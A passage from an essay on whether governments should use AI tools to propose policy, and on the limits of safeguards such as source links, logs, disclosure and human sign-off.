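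It is harder to say whether AI tools should propose policy options, because drawing up a list of options already involves some choices. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, written in early 2025, warns that a model may favour some political principles over others and hide the trade-offs. Suppose a minister asks how to shorten hospital waiting lists, and the tool ranks its ideas by the number of patients treated. Plans that put quick, simple operations first will rank above plans that put long operations for seriously ill people first, and the minister may never learn that the ranking involved that choice.

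The paper also points out that models tend to give standard answers and lack unwritten knowledge, such as how hospital managers get round a target. It quotes Tom Westgarth, then an AI policy adviser at TBI, who said officials should ask what valuable information they had "that is not written down on the internet". This fits the argument that TBI's advisers would be as important as its software.

By this standard, TBI's delivery dashboard is easier to defend than its policy black box, as long as it mainly tracks progress. Either tool would need more care if it recommended a course of action. It might be safest for ministers to draft a policy first, then ask the black box for the best objections to it. Ministers would still have to do the thinking, and the tool would supply the questions that Gilbert says nobody asks.

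### What safeguards can and cannot repair

Officials can catch the simplest errors if every claim comes with a quotation and a link, because they can then check that the source exists and supports the claim. But a briefing can be accurate in every line and still mislead by leaving something out. To catch an omission, someone has to know the subject or research it separately, perhaps by asking a critic of the policy what is missing.

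A good log would let an inquiry find out afterwards whether the tool gave bad advice or the minister ignored good advice. It would record the question, the documents the tool searched, the instructions, the model version and any changes officials made to the answer. Turobov and Coyle treat their written protocol as a governance document for similar reasons, according to Leam. But a log would not have saved the probation reform, and a government that controls its own logs can keep them secret or delete them.

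Disclosure goes furthest towards meeting Kidron's demand for openness, provided that it includes the evidence. A statement that AI helped to write a policy is nearly useless to the public. Publishing the sources, the main assumptions and the options ministers rejected would let outsiders find mistakes, as Rudge did. Governments have good reasons to keep some advice private, at least until they announce a decision, and leaders might ask fewer honest questions if they expected them to become public. Governments could compromise by publishing the evidence with the policy and keeping the leader's questions confidential for some years.

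Human sign-off gives the public someone to hold responsible. Turobov and Coyle want a named senior official in each department to approve its use of AI, including whether documents may be sent outside the department. But a signature proves little if the official had no time to check the work. Reviewers who checked Consult's answers for i.AI often spent only seconds on each, and a cabinet paper needs much longer. Officials who sign off a tool's work should have to record what they checked and changed.

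Sign-off also depends on officials who know enough to challenge the AI's advice. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally built this knowledge by gathering and summarising evidence, the work AI does most easily. If they stop doing it, fewer people may be able to spot a bad briefing in ten years' time. The paper suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior staff at first, while testing alternatives such as apprenticeships with senior officials or time on the front line.
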